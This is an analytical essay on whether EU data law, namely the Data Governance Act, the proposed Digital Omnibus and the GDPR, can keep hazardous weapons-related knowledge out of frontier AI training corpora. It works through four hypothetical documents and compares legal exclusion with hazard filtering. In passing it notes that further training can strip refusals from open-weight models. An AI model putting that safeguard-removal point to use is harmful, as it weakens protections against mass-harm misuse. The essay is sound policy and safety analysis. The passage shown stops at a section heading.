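# Can data governance law reach hazardous knowledge in the training data of frontier AI models?

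## Hazardous knowledge in training data, and what it means for a law to reach it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from text. Before a developer tunes a model to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests, the model learns to predict the next word across trillions of words, called the pretraining corpus. Most of the corpus is ordinary writing such as news, recipes, arguments and manuals, but some of it is hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would materially help someone cause mass harm, chiefly with biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

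Developers have mostly dealt with hazardous knowledge after a model has learned it, by training the model to refuse requests for it. Refusals are a weak protection in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because further training can remove the refusals. This has drawn interest to the training data, since a model that never learned the material can reveal much less.

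A developer may leave a document out of a training corpus for two unrelated reasons. In hazard filtering, the developer removes material because its content is hazardous. In legal exclusion, a law or licence forbids the use of a document, whether or not it is hazardous. Several European Union laws restrict how companies collect and use data, and they apply to the developers of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with privacy, authors and data markets in mind, so it is unclear whether the rules would keep a given dangerous page out of a corpus.

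### How developers build a corpus

The process is clearest when developers publish all of it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, follows the data from raw crawl to finished mixture. The team started with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, containing 252.6 billion documents in total. They used simple rules to cut these to 38.8 billion, dropping spam, adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols and anything not in English. Two thirds of the remaining documents were exact copies of others. Removing those, along with near-copies and repeated boilerplate, left 9.7 billion documents.

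The team then sorted the pages by topic and quality, trained many small models on different mixtures, and used their test results to decide how heavily to weight each group. This greatly increased the weight of science and software. Of the final mixture's 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 76.1% came from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.9% from program code. Nearly all the rest came from mathematical pages and papers.

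None of the web filters in that list targets weapons-related content, and the weighting slightly favors such content because much of it is in specialist science. Removing copies also has a legal side effect. Where near-identical pages existed at several addresses, the team kept the most recently crawled one, so the surviving copy may come from a different site, with different terms, than the copy a lawyer would look up.

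The PDFs came from a separate crawl. The crawler obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone, and it did not bypass paywalls. The team screened the results for personal data, using the rule of thumb that a document could stay if the people behind that type of document meant it for the public. This rule excludes bank statements but keeps conference papers, including their authors' names and employers. It also keeps papers on dangerous pathogens.

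Frontier companies disclose much less. EU law now requires them to publish a summary of their training content, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include Common Crawl, private datasets from third parties, some user conversations, synthetic text from earlier models, and OpenAI's own crawl of research repositories, document-sharing services and community sites. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists similar sources, plus commercially licensed datasets and "acquired physical texts", presumably mostly printed books. The research group AIAL collected 80 such summaries, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* reports vague and missing information. Outsiders cannot tell from these summaries whether a particular paper or forum thread was in the training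 data.

Synthetic text matters for the law because it can make a fact harder to trace to its source. Much of it is existing text, such as a web page, that a model has rephrased, translated or turned into questions and answers. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), a data contractor generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the model, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), about three quarters of the tokens that the developers kept from their public web datasets are synthetic. This process can keep a fact but drop the author's wording, name and licence. The fact then loses its provenance, the record of where data came from, who made it and on what terms someone obtained it. Developers can preserve that record. *MiST* (2026), a project that trains models on cybersecurity text, treats each generated sample as a derivative of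 its source, subject to the same care.

### What the hazardous part consists of

Most people picture hazardous knowledge as explicit instructions, such as a laboratory protocol or attack program complete enough to follow. Such instructions are rare. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of test questions about biological risk, estimates that only a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of biomedical articles concern methods that could contribute to a catastrophe.

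Searching for that fraction by name also returns a lot of other material. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, built a searchable index of 8.6 trillion tokens of the training data for Apertus, an open Swiss model, and looked for 17 terms connected with chemical weapons and explosives. About 2.96 million English documents contained at least one. Most of the hits were for well-known compounds in contexts unrelated to weapons. The few terms with no innocent meaning also appeared, including in substantial numbers in languages other than English, where many filters are weaker.

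Specialist facts that are individually harmless are harder to classify. How a family of viruses enters cells, or how a program handles memory, is textbook material, but an attacker needs a good deal of it. Researchers test models' knowledge of such facts with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes WMDP's questions as covering prerequisite, adjacent or component knowledge. The test deliberately leaves out anything too sensitive to publish. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the test's developers removed every question that an expert flagged as sensitive and had two more experts check each biology and chemistry question. The field's standard test of hazardous knowledge therefore measures only related knowledge, and most published evidence about filtering has the same limitation.

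Models can also combine facts scattered across their training data. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers further trained a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then state that the city was Paris and use that fact to answer other questions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes a related ability. Identifying a city from distances is very different from weapons work, but the result is a reason to doubt that deleting the page that states a conclusion always prevents a model from reaching it.

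Raw biological data is a separate category that includes genetic sequences, laboratory measurements, and tables that link a change in a virus to a change in its behaviour. A specialised biological model can learn a lot from such a table, even though a person skimming it would learn little. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes access controls on a narrow part of newly created pathogen data, imposed before the data is generally available to AI developers. It would leave the vast majority of biological data unrestricted. The paper acknowledges that its scheme would need revision if models can generalise well enough from plain sequences, which are already plentiful.

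### Why the same text serves defenders and attackers

Nearly all of this material is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. In cybersecurity the two overlap almost completely, because an administrator patching a software flaw and an intruder exploiting it need the same description of the flaw. *MiST* acknowledges that its own training, which improves a model's analysis of vulnerabilities, may also make attacks easier.

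In biology, a model that can predict which changes make a virus more virulent draws on the same data as a model that checks whether a virus used to carry a vaccine is harmless. The National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, argue in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that nobody can pick out in advance the data points whose removal would stop the risky prediction and spare the useful one. The main remaining option is to remove large swaths of data, which they consider impractical and more likely to hinder research than to help security.

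This seems to contradict Marshall and colleagues, who think that developers can isolate a small high-risk core and leave the rest of biology alone. I would be wrong to treat the two as answers to one question,

 because they concern different material. Marshall and colleagues sort topics in writing, where an expert can read a protocol and see what it is for. The National Academies had biological datasets in mind, where nobody can read off what a neural network will learn from a given row. A narrow cut looks feasible for text and much less so for raw data.

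Even for text, separating hazardous from harmless data is imprecise. Marshall and colleagues put general methods of virus engineering in a middle tier, open to verified scientists and closed to everyone else. But data in a training corpus shapes the model for every user, unless the developer trains a separate model for vetted users. Unwanted passages also often appear in otherwise harmless documents (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026), so removing whole documents discards good text too. And whether a piece of data is harmful at all depends on context, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

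### Four documents

Four imaginary documents cover most of the routes by which such material could enter a corpus.

- Document A is an open-access virology article on how a virus adapts to new hosts. Its free licence lets anyone copy and reuse it. It consists of specialist facts.
- Document B is a chapter on laboratory technique from a commercial microbiology textbook. The copy in circulation comes from a pirate library. It too consists of specialist facts, better organised than in A.
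- Document C is a forum post in which a hobbyist, writing under a real name, describes work with dangerous chemicals. It contains explicit instructions, of amateur quality.
- Document D is a table of measurements on variants of a pathogen. A public health laboratory holds it and has never published it. It is raw biological data.

A would enter a training corpus most easily, because its free licence is a reason to include it. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a corpus built mainly from permissively licensed text to lower legal risk, and it includes scientific papers and medical data from PubMed. Textbooks like the one behind B are also normal training data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) lists medical textbooks among its sources, though nothing in it suggests they were pirated. Pirate copies are a familiar enough problem that OpenAI uses a US government list of piracy sites as a signal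 when it decides which websites to exclude. Any broad crawl could pick up C. D would enter a corpus only if someone shared, sold or leaked it, because crawlers can't find it.

We assume that a careful specialist would want all four kept out of a general-purpose model. This is debatable for A, since vaccine researchers would want a model to know what A contains. Using the same assumption throughout lets us compare laws.

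### Five questions to put to a law

1. Whom does it bind? Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, trace a supply chain that runs from the producers of data through aggregators such as Common Crawl to processors, model developers and data vendors. A duty on one of them leaves the others free.
2. What data does it cover? A law may apply to published works only, or to personal data only.
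3. What is the trigger, the fact that brings the duty into play? Examples are that a person is identifiable or that a work is protected.
4. When does it act: before publication, between publication and training, or after training? Data costs almost nothing to copy, and one person's use leaves it intact for the next, so control becomes much harder once a document is public.
5. What remedy follows? It could be a fine, damages, deletion of the document or withdrawal of the model. Deleting a document from a corpus changes nothing in a model that has already learned from it.

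A hypothetical rule illustrates the questions. Suppose a parliament bans companies from training AI models on anything published in the last five years, and lets a regulator fine offenders and order them to delete the banned material from the corpus. Article A was published last year, and textbook B and post C are ten years old.

The rule binds companies that train models, but it places no duties on the journal, the pirate library, the forum or the laboratory. It covers only published documents with a recent date. It applies after publication and before training, so A stays online, where any person or any model with a search tool can still read it. The remedy removes material from the training corpus but doesn't change models that have already been trained.

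So the company must leave out A for the next four years, but it may train on B and C. The rule doesn't cover D because nobody has published it, so a company that obtained the table could use it freely. Read literally, the rule also wouldn't cover a version of A that the company had a model reword and then kept in-house.

### Recall and false-positive rate

The invented rule removed one of the four documents, but its recall and false-positive rate show that it was no better than nothing. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that a rule removes. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it removes.

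Suppose a corpus has one million documents, 100 of them hazardous, and 30% of both the hazardous and the harmless documents are less than five years old. The rule removes these newer documents, 30 hazardous and 299,970 harmless, so its recall and false-positive rate are both 30%. Removing 30% of the corpus at random would have about the same effect. Any trigger that is statistically unrelated to hazard will give roughly equal rates, however strict the law or large the fine, and the only way to remove more of the hazardous material is to remove more of everything. To reach hazardous knowledge in a useful sense, a law needs a recall well above its false-positive rate.

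A good filter has a different problem. Hazardous documents are so rare that most of what it removes can be harmless. Suppose a filter for a corpus of a million documents removes 90 of the 100 hazardous ones and only 1% of the rest, which is 9,999 documents. More than 99 of every 100 documents removed are then harmless. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for text about biological threats that was designed with this trade-off in mind. The filter starts with a keyword search, which takes little compute but flags a lot of harmless biology. In the fuller version, a trained classifier then scores the flagged documents, and those below a threshold go back into the corpus. The researchers chose to err towards removing too much.

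Both rates count documents rather than the facts a model can learn from them. If ten documents state the same fact and a rule removes nine, recall is 90%, but the fact is still in the training data. Removing the nine may still make a model less likely to retain the fact, since research on memorisation that Altemir Mariñas and colleagues cite suggests that how often information occurs affects whether a model retains it.

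### The laws and the technical alternative

The Data Governance Act sets conditions for sharing data, including rules for data intermediation services, which arrange commercial data sharing between data users and the holders or subjects of the data. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would merge this act and several other data laws into the Data Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of information about identifiable people. Copyright law restricts the copying of protected works, but its text and data mining exception allows automated copying for analysis. One form of the exception applies only if the rightholder has not opted out. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to describe their training data using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of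 Training Content* (2025). Developers of the most capable models have further duties under the act to manage systemic risk.

The technical alternative is hazard filtering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as an effective way to limit dual-use knowledge in models, but warns that experiments with it are expensive, slow and prone to error.

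## The Data Governance Act and the rules due to replace it

The European Parliament and Council passed the *Data Governance Act* (2022) mainly to get more data shared. One of its articles also names safety and public health as reasons to control data, which can make the Act seem suited to keeping dangerous material out of a corpus. Public bodies hold a lot of confidential business information, statistics and personal records that researchers and companies could use, but much of it goes unused because releasing it lawfully takes time and expertise. The Act is meant to make releasing it easier. According to its recitals, the numbered explanations that precede a law's binding articles, a common European market for data could be pivotal for the rapid development of AI.

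### Three regimes

Chapter II covers the re-use of public-sector data, meaning its use for anything other than the public task that produced it. The chapter applies only to data protected on grounds of commercial confidentiality, statistical confidentiality, other people's intellectual property, or personal data protection. A health agency's file of confidential results from drug companies would be an example.

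A public body doesn't have to let anyone re-use such data. If it does, its conditions must be transparent, proportionate, non-discriminatory and objectively justified, and it must preserve whatever the law protects. It can anonymise personal data or remove trade secrets before sharing the data. It can also confine the user to a secure processing environment, a computer system in which the body controls what the user can display, store, download and calculate. It normally has two months to decide on a request. It generally can't give one user exclusive rights, and the exceptions last at most 12 months.

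Chapter III regulates data intermediation services, the brokers of the data market. A broker must notify a national authority before it starts but doesn't need permission. It must run the service through a separate legal entity, use the data only to pass it on, give everyone fair access and keep a log of its activity. The authority can fine a broker that breaks these rules, and can suspend or close the service.

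Chapter IV concerns data altruism, in which people and organisations give data for purposes such as health research without payment beyond their costs. A not-for-profit organisation that collects donated data can register and use an official label. It must then record who used the data, when, and for what declared purpose, and report on this every year. Nobody has to register to collect donated data. One stated aim of the chapter is to build pools of data large enough for machine learning.

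The Act therefore places duties on public bodies, brokers, registered altruism organisations, and anyone who obtains protected data from a public body, but not on a company that downloads text from the open web.

### Crawlers, hosts and vendors

Developers rarely gather all their training data themselves, so the Act might still matter if it bound their suppliers. That depends mostly on Article 2(11), which defines a data intermediation service as one that "aims to establish commercial relationships" for sharing data between data users and an open-ended number of data holders or data subjects. The definition excludes several kinds of service, including the non-commercial sharing services that public bodies run.

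A web crawler such as Common Crawl doesn't fit the definition. It copies pages from sites whose owners mostly have no dealings with it, then gives the copies away. This doesn't create a commercial relationship between the site owner and the AI developer, and isn't meant to.

Sites that host datasets are mostly outside the definition too. Recital 29 excludes repositories that make research data available on open-access principles. Under recital 49, the Act does not affect private organisations that share content under open licences, such as academic archives, collaborative knowledge platforms and open-source software sites. Ordinary storage and file-sharing tools are also excluded if the provider neither aims to set up commercial relationships nor gets information about them. A host that began selling access on behalf of its uploaders would look much more like a data marketplace, which recital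 28 gives as an example of a regulated service. The Act doesn't define "commercial relationship", so some cases are borderline, such as a host that merely forwards requests for access to a restricted dataset.

Data vendors benefit from two exclusions. Article 2(11)(a) excludes services that obtain data from its holders, add substantial value by aggregating, enriching or transforming it, and license the result themselves. This probably covers the contractor that generated synthetic text for Arcee's Trinity Large, if it counts as obtaining data from holders. Article 2(11)(b) excludes services that focus on copyright-protected content, which would include an agency that licenses textbooks or newspapers to AI companies.

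That leaves brokers of material that copyright mostly doesn't protect, such as sensor readings or laboratory measurements. This material is a very small part of a language model's training data, though it could matter more for specialised biological models.

Article 3(2) excludes some data from Chapter II, the chapter on re-use. The chapter doesn't apply to data held by educational establishments, so it doesn't cover a university's virology data, but it may cover data held by a public research institute that isn't a university. It also doesn't apply to data that a public body protects for reasons of public security, defence or national security. When a state formally treats a dataset as dangerous, the dataset therefore falls under national security rules, which are probably stricter, instead of Chapter II.

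### The case that the Act reaches hazard

There is still an argument that the Act could control hazardous data, and parts of it are quite good. It has three premises:

1. The EU can declare a category of public-sector data highly sensitive because sending it abroad would endanger safety or public health, and the European Commission must then attach conditions to the transfer.
2. A public body can keep users inside a secure processing environment and veto what they take out.
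3. Brokers must keep abusive users away from the data they handle.

If all three hold, a developer could get dangerous unpublished data from a laboratory or a broker only under supervision. The argument doesn't cover published text, the source of most of a language model's hazardous knowledge. At best, it applies to raw data like document D.

Article 5(13) of the Data Governance Act allows other EU laws to deem certain non-personal data held by public bodies highly sensitive. They may do so if transferring the data outside the EU may put at risk public policy objectives "such as safety and public health", or may allow someone to re-identify the people behind anonymised data. Once such a law exists, the Commission must set special conditions for these transfers. The conditions can include technical arrangements, limits on what recipients abroad may do with the data, limits on who may receive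 it and, in exceptional cases, restrictions on the transfer itself.

The safety ground fits hazardous data well. Measurements of how mutations affect the spread of a virus fall within its ordinary meaning, so a law could name them. The focus on transfers abroad is a limited weakness, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. However, a developer in Paris could use the same measurements without meeting the special conditions.

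The larger problem is that Chapter II covers only data protected on one of four grounds. If a laboratory makes its own measurements of a pathogen, and the resulting table contains no company's secrets, no one else's intellectual property and no patient's details, none of those grounds applies and the chapter doesn't cover the table. If the state protects the table for public security instead, Article 3(2) excludes it. On a strict reading, then, Article 5(13) can restrict dangerous data only when the data is also confidential or someone else's property. A new law could avoid this limit by defining its own scope, but the restriction would then come mostly from that law rather than from Article 5(13).

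Secure processing environments under the Data Governance Act impose stricter controls than any a developer meets on the open web. The public body can check the process and the results, and it can block any output that would endanger the rights or interests of third parties. The definition of the environment includes calculating derived data with algorithms, so it would plausibly cover training a model inside it. The public body could then inspect the trained model, as a result of the processing, before release.

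Recital 15 allows only the conditions needed to keep computer systems intact and to protect whatever rights and interests third parties have "in the data". Those third parties are the companies and people whose information is in the dataset, so it is difficult to count a weapon's potential victims among them. However, Article 5(2) allows conditions that the "nature of the data" objectively justifies, and danger is arguably part of a dataset's nature. Recitals guide the reading of a law but are not binding on their own, so a laboratory that imposed a safety condition would have an argument for it, though an untested one.

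Secure environments may also keep data out of frontier models in practice, because nobody is likely to pretrain a model on trillions of words inside a public health agency's computer system. A dataset available only there is effectively excluded from a general-purpose corpus. A harmless dataset under the same restriction would be excluded too, and a developer could still train a small biological model inside the secure environment.

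**The broker's duties (premise 3).** Article 12(g) requires a broker to have procedures against "fraudulent or abusive practices" by parties seeking access. This would clearly cover someone who lies about their identity to buy pathogen data. Recital 36 gives the example of excluding data users who breach the terms of service or break existing law. A broker could therefore ban weapons work in its terms and enforce the ban.

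A frontier developer would usually pass this test. It gives its real name, pays the price and wants the data for a lawful purpose, training a general-purpose model. Article 12(f) also requires the broker to offer fair, transparent and non-discriminatory access, so the broker could face legal difficulty if it refused an honest customer because of what a model might later output.

Article 12(j) is more promising because it obliges brokers to prevent access to or transfer of non-personal data when either would be unlawful under EU or national law. For example, if export-control law forbids sending a dataset abroad, the broker has to take measures to stop the transfer. The prohibition comes from export-control law, and the Data Governance Act gives the broker a duty to respect it as well. Together with the compulsory activity log, this duty could help an authority trace where a dataset went.

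The Act contains several controls that a hazard rule could use, but it has no such rule, so a legislature would have to write one.

### The health data law that used Article 5(13)

The EU has used Article 5(13) at least once, in the European Health Data Space Regulation of 2025. This law requires hospitals, registries and many other holders of health data to make that data available for research and certain other purposes. Applicants request a permit from a national health data access body. Most of these rules are due to apply from March 2029.

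Article 88 of the regulation deems some non-personal health data highly sensitive within the meaning of Article 5(13). It covers data based on individual people's health data, where sending it abroad creates a risk that someone could re-identify them. The reasons it lists for this risk are the small number of people in a dataset, their being geographically scattered, and expected advances in technology. An anonymised dataset on a rare disease would be a typical case. A table about laboratory variants of a virus isn't based on individual people's health data, so the article wouldn't apply however dangerous the table was.

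The same regulation lists data on pathogens that affect human health among the categories that holders of health data must make available. It permits the data to be used for training and testing algorithms as part of health-related scientific research. On its face, the law could make document D easier to obtain if the laboratory counts as a holder of health data.

It has some protection against misuse, more than the Data Governance Act has. Article 54 prohibits using the data to develop products or services that may harm people or society, such as weaponry. The access body must also consider risks to public security when it decides on a permit. These provisions work best when an applicant has a bad purpose or an official recognises that a dataset is dangerous. They work less well when an honest applicant wants ordinary-looking pathogen data for a medical model that others could later misuse.

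The secure environment is a strong safeguard for patients but a weaker one against the spread of hazardous data. Users work inside it and can take out only non-personal data. Measurements of a virus are already non-personal, so the download rule alone wouldn't stop users from taking them out. The access body would have to prevent this through the permit.

### Research data and the pull towards openness

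EU policy on publicly funded research generally favours openness, though a few provisions could restrict hazardous data. The main law, the Open Data Directive of 2019, requires member states to adopt policies that make publicly funded research data openly available by default. Once researchers have put such data in a public repository, it must generally be open to commercial as well as non-commercial re-use, so an AI company may use it on the same terms as a university.

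The Data Governance Act supports this approach. Under recital 9, member states should encourage public bodies to create data that is "open by design and by default". Recital 16 uses softer wording for protected data that could serve scientific research: "as open as possible, as closed as necessary".

The EU's Open Data Directive lists security among the concerns that national policies must take into account, along with privacy, intellectual property and legitimate commercial interests. It also excludes documents that national law closes to protect public security. A member state could therefore withhold a narrow set of pathogen data without breaking the directive, and the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues for tiered access to new pathogen data looks compatible with it.

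In practice, the default of publishing research data probably matters more than the exception that allows withholding it. Funders and governments want research groups to publish, so a group that withholds data needs a reason, and someone has to notice that reason. A privacy officer will usually catch patients' names in a spreadsheet. But it takes a specialist to spot that a harmless-looking table would help a model predict more dangerous viruses, and the directive doesn't require anyone to consult one.

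A smaller complication is the rule against exclusive arrangements in Article 4 of the Data Governance Act, which normally prevents a public body from reserving protected data for one trusted partner. The body could still set criteria that any qualified laboratory might meet. Recital 15 generally treats a preference for scientific research as non-discriminatory, which would leave room for a vetting scheme, though a company could argue that it does scientific research too.

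### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus is an early product of the European Commission's promise to "stress-test" all EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, describes the plan to merge five data acts into two, the GDPR and the Data Act. The Omnibus would repeal the Data Governance Act and the Open Data Directive and move the surviving rules into new chapters of the Data Act, a 2023 law best known for giving people access to data from their connected devices. It would also amend the GDPR, including on AI training.

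The June draft puts the rules on open data and on protected public-sector data in one chapter but keeps them distinct. Under the draft, public bodies should apply the open-data rules whenever possible, and the stricter rules only where a document contains protected information. The grounds for protection would still be confidentiality, intellectual property and personal data, and would not include hazard. Public bodies would still have no duty to allow the re-use of protected data, and the rules for protected data would still not cover data held by educational establishments.

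The rules for brokers would change more. Registration would become voluntary, and neutral brokers could use it to distinguish themselves from competitors. The draft's stated reasons are that compulsory rules created unnecessary costs in a young market and that strict rules made it hard for brokers to find a sustainable business model. A broker could also offer other services from within the same company if it kept them functionally separate. For data altruism, the draft drops the planned rulebook, the common consent form and the provisions on national policies.

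This would weaken the third premise above. At present every broker within the definition has to guard against abusive access and unlawful transfers. If these duties became conditions of a voluntary label, a broker that didn't want to check its customers could operate without the label. Other laws, such as export controls, would still apply to it. The loss might be small, since the present duties cover so few suppliers of training data.

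Critics of the proposal have mostly had other concerns. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) called for the new chapters to be rejected unless they restore or improve existing safeguards, and warned of a shift in power in the name of simplification. A draft opinion for Parliament's legal affairs committee (JURI Committee, 2026) sought to keep brokers neutral and trustworthy by strengthening safeguards on transparency, security, accountability and secondary uses of data. The safeguards on accountability and secondary uses could help trace hazardous data, though the draft presents them as ways to build trust in data sharing. Over the summer, members of Parliament also tabled amendments on open licences and exclusive agreements, which the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ welcomed in *Ανοιχτές άδειες και αποκλειστικές συμφωνίες* (2026).

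Parliament and the Council of the EU, which must both agree on the law, are at different stages. In early October, member states were close to a common position, while the camps in Parliament were still far apart, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The Council announced the member states' agreement on 21 October in a press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026). The agreed position may differ in detail from the June draft. The Council will take this position into trilogues, the three-way negotiations with Parliament and the Commission, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

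Parliament isn't ready for those negotiations. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June that included new rules on data intermediation, as MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) noted. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business confederation, reported in its 7 December 2026 notice *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had since paused its negotiations after disputes inside the EPP, Parliament's largest political group. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) mentions votes on two other simplification packages at the late-November session, but none on this one.

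In March, government leaders asked for agreement on all pending omnibus packages by the end of 2026. That deadline now looks unachievable for the Digital Omnibus's data provisions, and the Data Governance Act remains in force in the meantime.

### Documents A to D

Recital 49 leaves material like Document A, the open-access virology article, unaffected. Neither the journal nor the crawler that copies the article is a broker, and the free licence permits re-use, so the Act does nothing to keep A out of a corpus.

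It does nothing about B or C either. The pirate library that the textbook chapter came from doesn't arrange deals between publishers and developers, and the copyright exclusion would cover even a lawful service focused on licensing such books. The forum that carries C is a place for conversation, so it isn't a data intermediation service. C contains personal data, but the Act leaves that to the GDPR.

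D is the only document with a real chance of coming under the Act, because a public health laboratory is normally a public sector body. Suppose the table includes results that a vaccine company supplied in confidence, which brings it within Chapter II. An American developer finds the table through the national information point, which must publish a searchable list of available data resources, and asks for a copy.

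The laboratory can refuse. The developer may then ask an impartial body to review the decision, but the Act gives the developer no right to the data. If the laboratory is willing, it can remove or aggregate the company's results, or let the developer work in a secure environment. A developer that wants to take the confidential part to the United States must say so when it applies, sign a contract promising to respect confidentiality and intellectual property, and accept the jurisdiction of the laboratory's home courts. These steps protect the vaccine company, but none of them requires anyone to consider whether the table could help make a pathogen more dangerous. The Act would allow the laboratory's director either to keep D out of the corpus or to let it in.

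Without the company's results, D would probably fall outside Chapter II. The laboratory could still leave D unpublished where national law allows, for example on grounds of public security. If it put D in an open repository, the open-data rules would favour re-use by anyone. If D leaked and a crawler collected it, the Act would not require a developer unconnected to the laboratory to remove it, or to withdraw a model already trained on it.

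The Act therefore has no effect on three of the four documents, and for the fourth it supports a decision the laboratory was already free to make. Its false-positive rate on a web corpus would also be close to zero, because it removes almost nothing from the open web. It restricts much more unpublished public-sector data, but on grounds unrelated to hazard, so a confidential table of cement prices gets the same protection as D.

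## The GDPR: personal data in the corpus

The Data Governance Act leaves the personal data in document C, the hobbyist's forum post, to the GDPR, which has applied across the EU since 2018. The GDPR binds AI developers directly, including foreign ones that offer services to people in the EU, and the maximum fine for a large company is 4% of worldwide turnover. It also comes closest, of the laws in this comparison, to mentioning the kind of harm a weapon does.

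### When training on scraped text counts

Personal data is any information about an identifiable living person. Processing is almost anything one can do with that information, including downloading and storing it. The GDPR has no general exemption for public information, so a developer starts processing personal data when its crawler saves a page that names somebody, before any training. Even the virology article, document A, contains a little personal data because it lists its authors and their employers.

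The GDPR still covers a text with the names removed if someone could identify a person in it by means they are reasonably likely to use. A job title and a small town can be enough. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that coded records can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key, but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. The case concerned the Single Resolution Board, a banking authority.

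Whether a trained model contains personal data is a separate question. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, only numerical relations between fragments of words. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, was more cautious later that year in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. According to SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models*, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into it or extract their data with queries. If the developer can't show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR applies to the model too, according to Privacy-Web's *Hoe verhoudt de AVG zich tot AI-toepassingen*. A model that passes this test can still give instructions for making a nerve agent, because the test covers only personal data.

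### Legitimate interest in three steps

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis. Developers can't ask everyone on the web for consent, so they mostly rely on Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing for a company's legitimate interests. The EDPB accepts this basis for AI models, but the law firm CMS notes in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* that the company must be able to demonstrate that it meets a three-step test.

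Under the **purpose test**, the interest must be lawful, clearly defined and real. The EDPB's examples include developing a chatbot that assists users and improving cybersecurity. Nearly every developer passes this test.

**Necessity.** The company must need the personal data for that purpose. If it could build an equally good model with less personal data, it should use less. Developers can partly meet this requirement by masking phone numbers and email addresses, which a chatbot does not need to memorise. Masking leaves the rest of the page in the corpus.

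**Balance.** People's rights and interests must not outweigh the company's interest. The balance depends largely on how people could reasonably expect their text to be used, which varies with the site, its privacy settings and whether they know the text is online. Safeguards can shift the balance in the company's favour. Those the EDPB suggests include a delay between collection and training, an opt-out that needs no justification, and not scraping sites that object.

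One suggested safeguard, a little like hazard filtering, is for developers to leave out publications that might expose particular people to abuse or physical harm. But this concerns risks to the people a text is about, such as someone in hiding whose address appears on a web page, whereas a paper on virus transmission endangers people it never mentions.

Article 9 sets stricter rules for sensitive data. It prohibits processing data about health, genetics, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other matters unless an exception applies, and a legitimate interest isn't enough. The most useful exception for crawlers covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. It would cover a blogger's account of their own illness but not of a neighbour's.

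The Court of Justice interpreted this prohibition very strictly in a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Applied literally, that would make almost any web corpus unlawful, but authorities haven't enforced it that way. The sensitive categories don't include weapons knowledge.

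### The case that the GDPR reaches hazard

Several provisions of the GDPR concern risk in broad terms. Article 24 requires a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to take measures that suit the risks to "the rights and freedoms of natural persons". Article 35 requires the controller to assess the impact of the processing in advance if the risk is likely to be high. If the controller can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the data protection authority, which can forbid the processing. Recital 75 includes physical damage among the relevant harms.

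Training a frontier model on web text involves processing personal data on an enormous scale, and one risk is that the model helps someone kill many people. On this argument, the developer must assess and reduce that risk, and filtering hazardous material out of the training data is an obvious way to reduce it.

Much of this is right. A web corpus certainly contains personal data, and "natural persons" is broad enough to include people whose data the company never touched. Article 35's list of what an assessment must contain is narrower and refers to risks to data subjects, the people the data is about. The difference may not matter much in practice, because the victims of a large attack would include many people who appear somewhere in the corpus. Nobody needs to prove that an attack is likely, because severity counts as well as likelihood.

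The weak premise is that the harm comes from processing *personal data*, which is how recital 75 describes the risks. Removing all personal data from the corpus would prevent a model from revealing the address of someone hiding from a violent former partner, but the model could still help someone make a pathogen more transmissible. Training on the corpus causes both risks, but personal data contributes only to the first.

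A defender of the argument could reply that training is a single operation whose context and purposes are assessed as a whole under the law. The EDPB's Opinion gives this reply some support, because it allows authorities judging the further consequences of processing to consider a developer's controls against harmful uses of a generative model, including phishing and disinformation. A model can write a phishing email without using anybody's personal data, so the Board has gone somewhat beyond the strict causal test. However, the Board was discussing the interests of data subjects, and its examples don't include weapons.

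Another problem is that these duties are meant to protect personal data. Article 24 requires measures to ensure that processing complies with the GDPR, and Article 35 requires an assessment of the effects on the protection of personal data. A court would probably reject the argument that they require a developer to delete virology papers, and no authority appears to have tried it. Even if the argument succeeded, a developer could remove the personal data from its corpus to escape the duty and still keep the hazardous text.

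### Document C without its author

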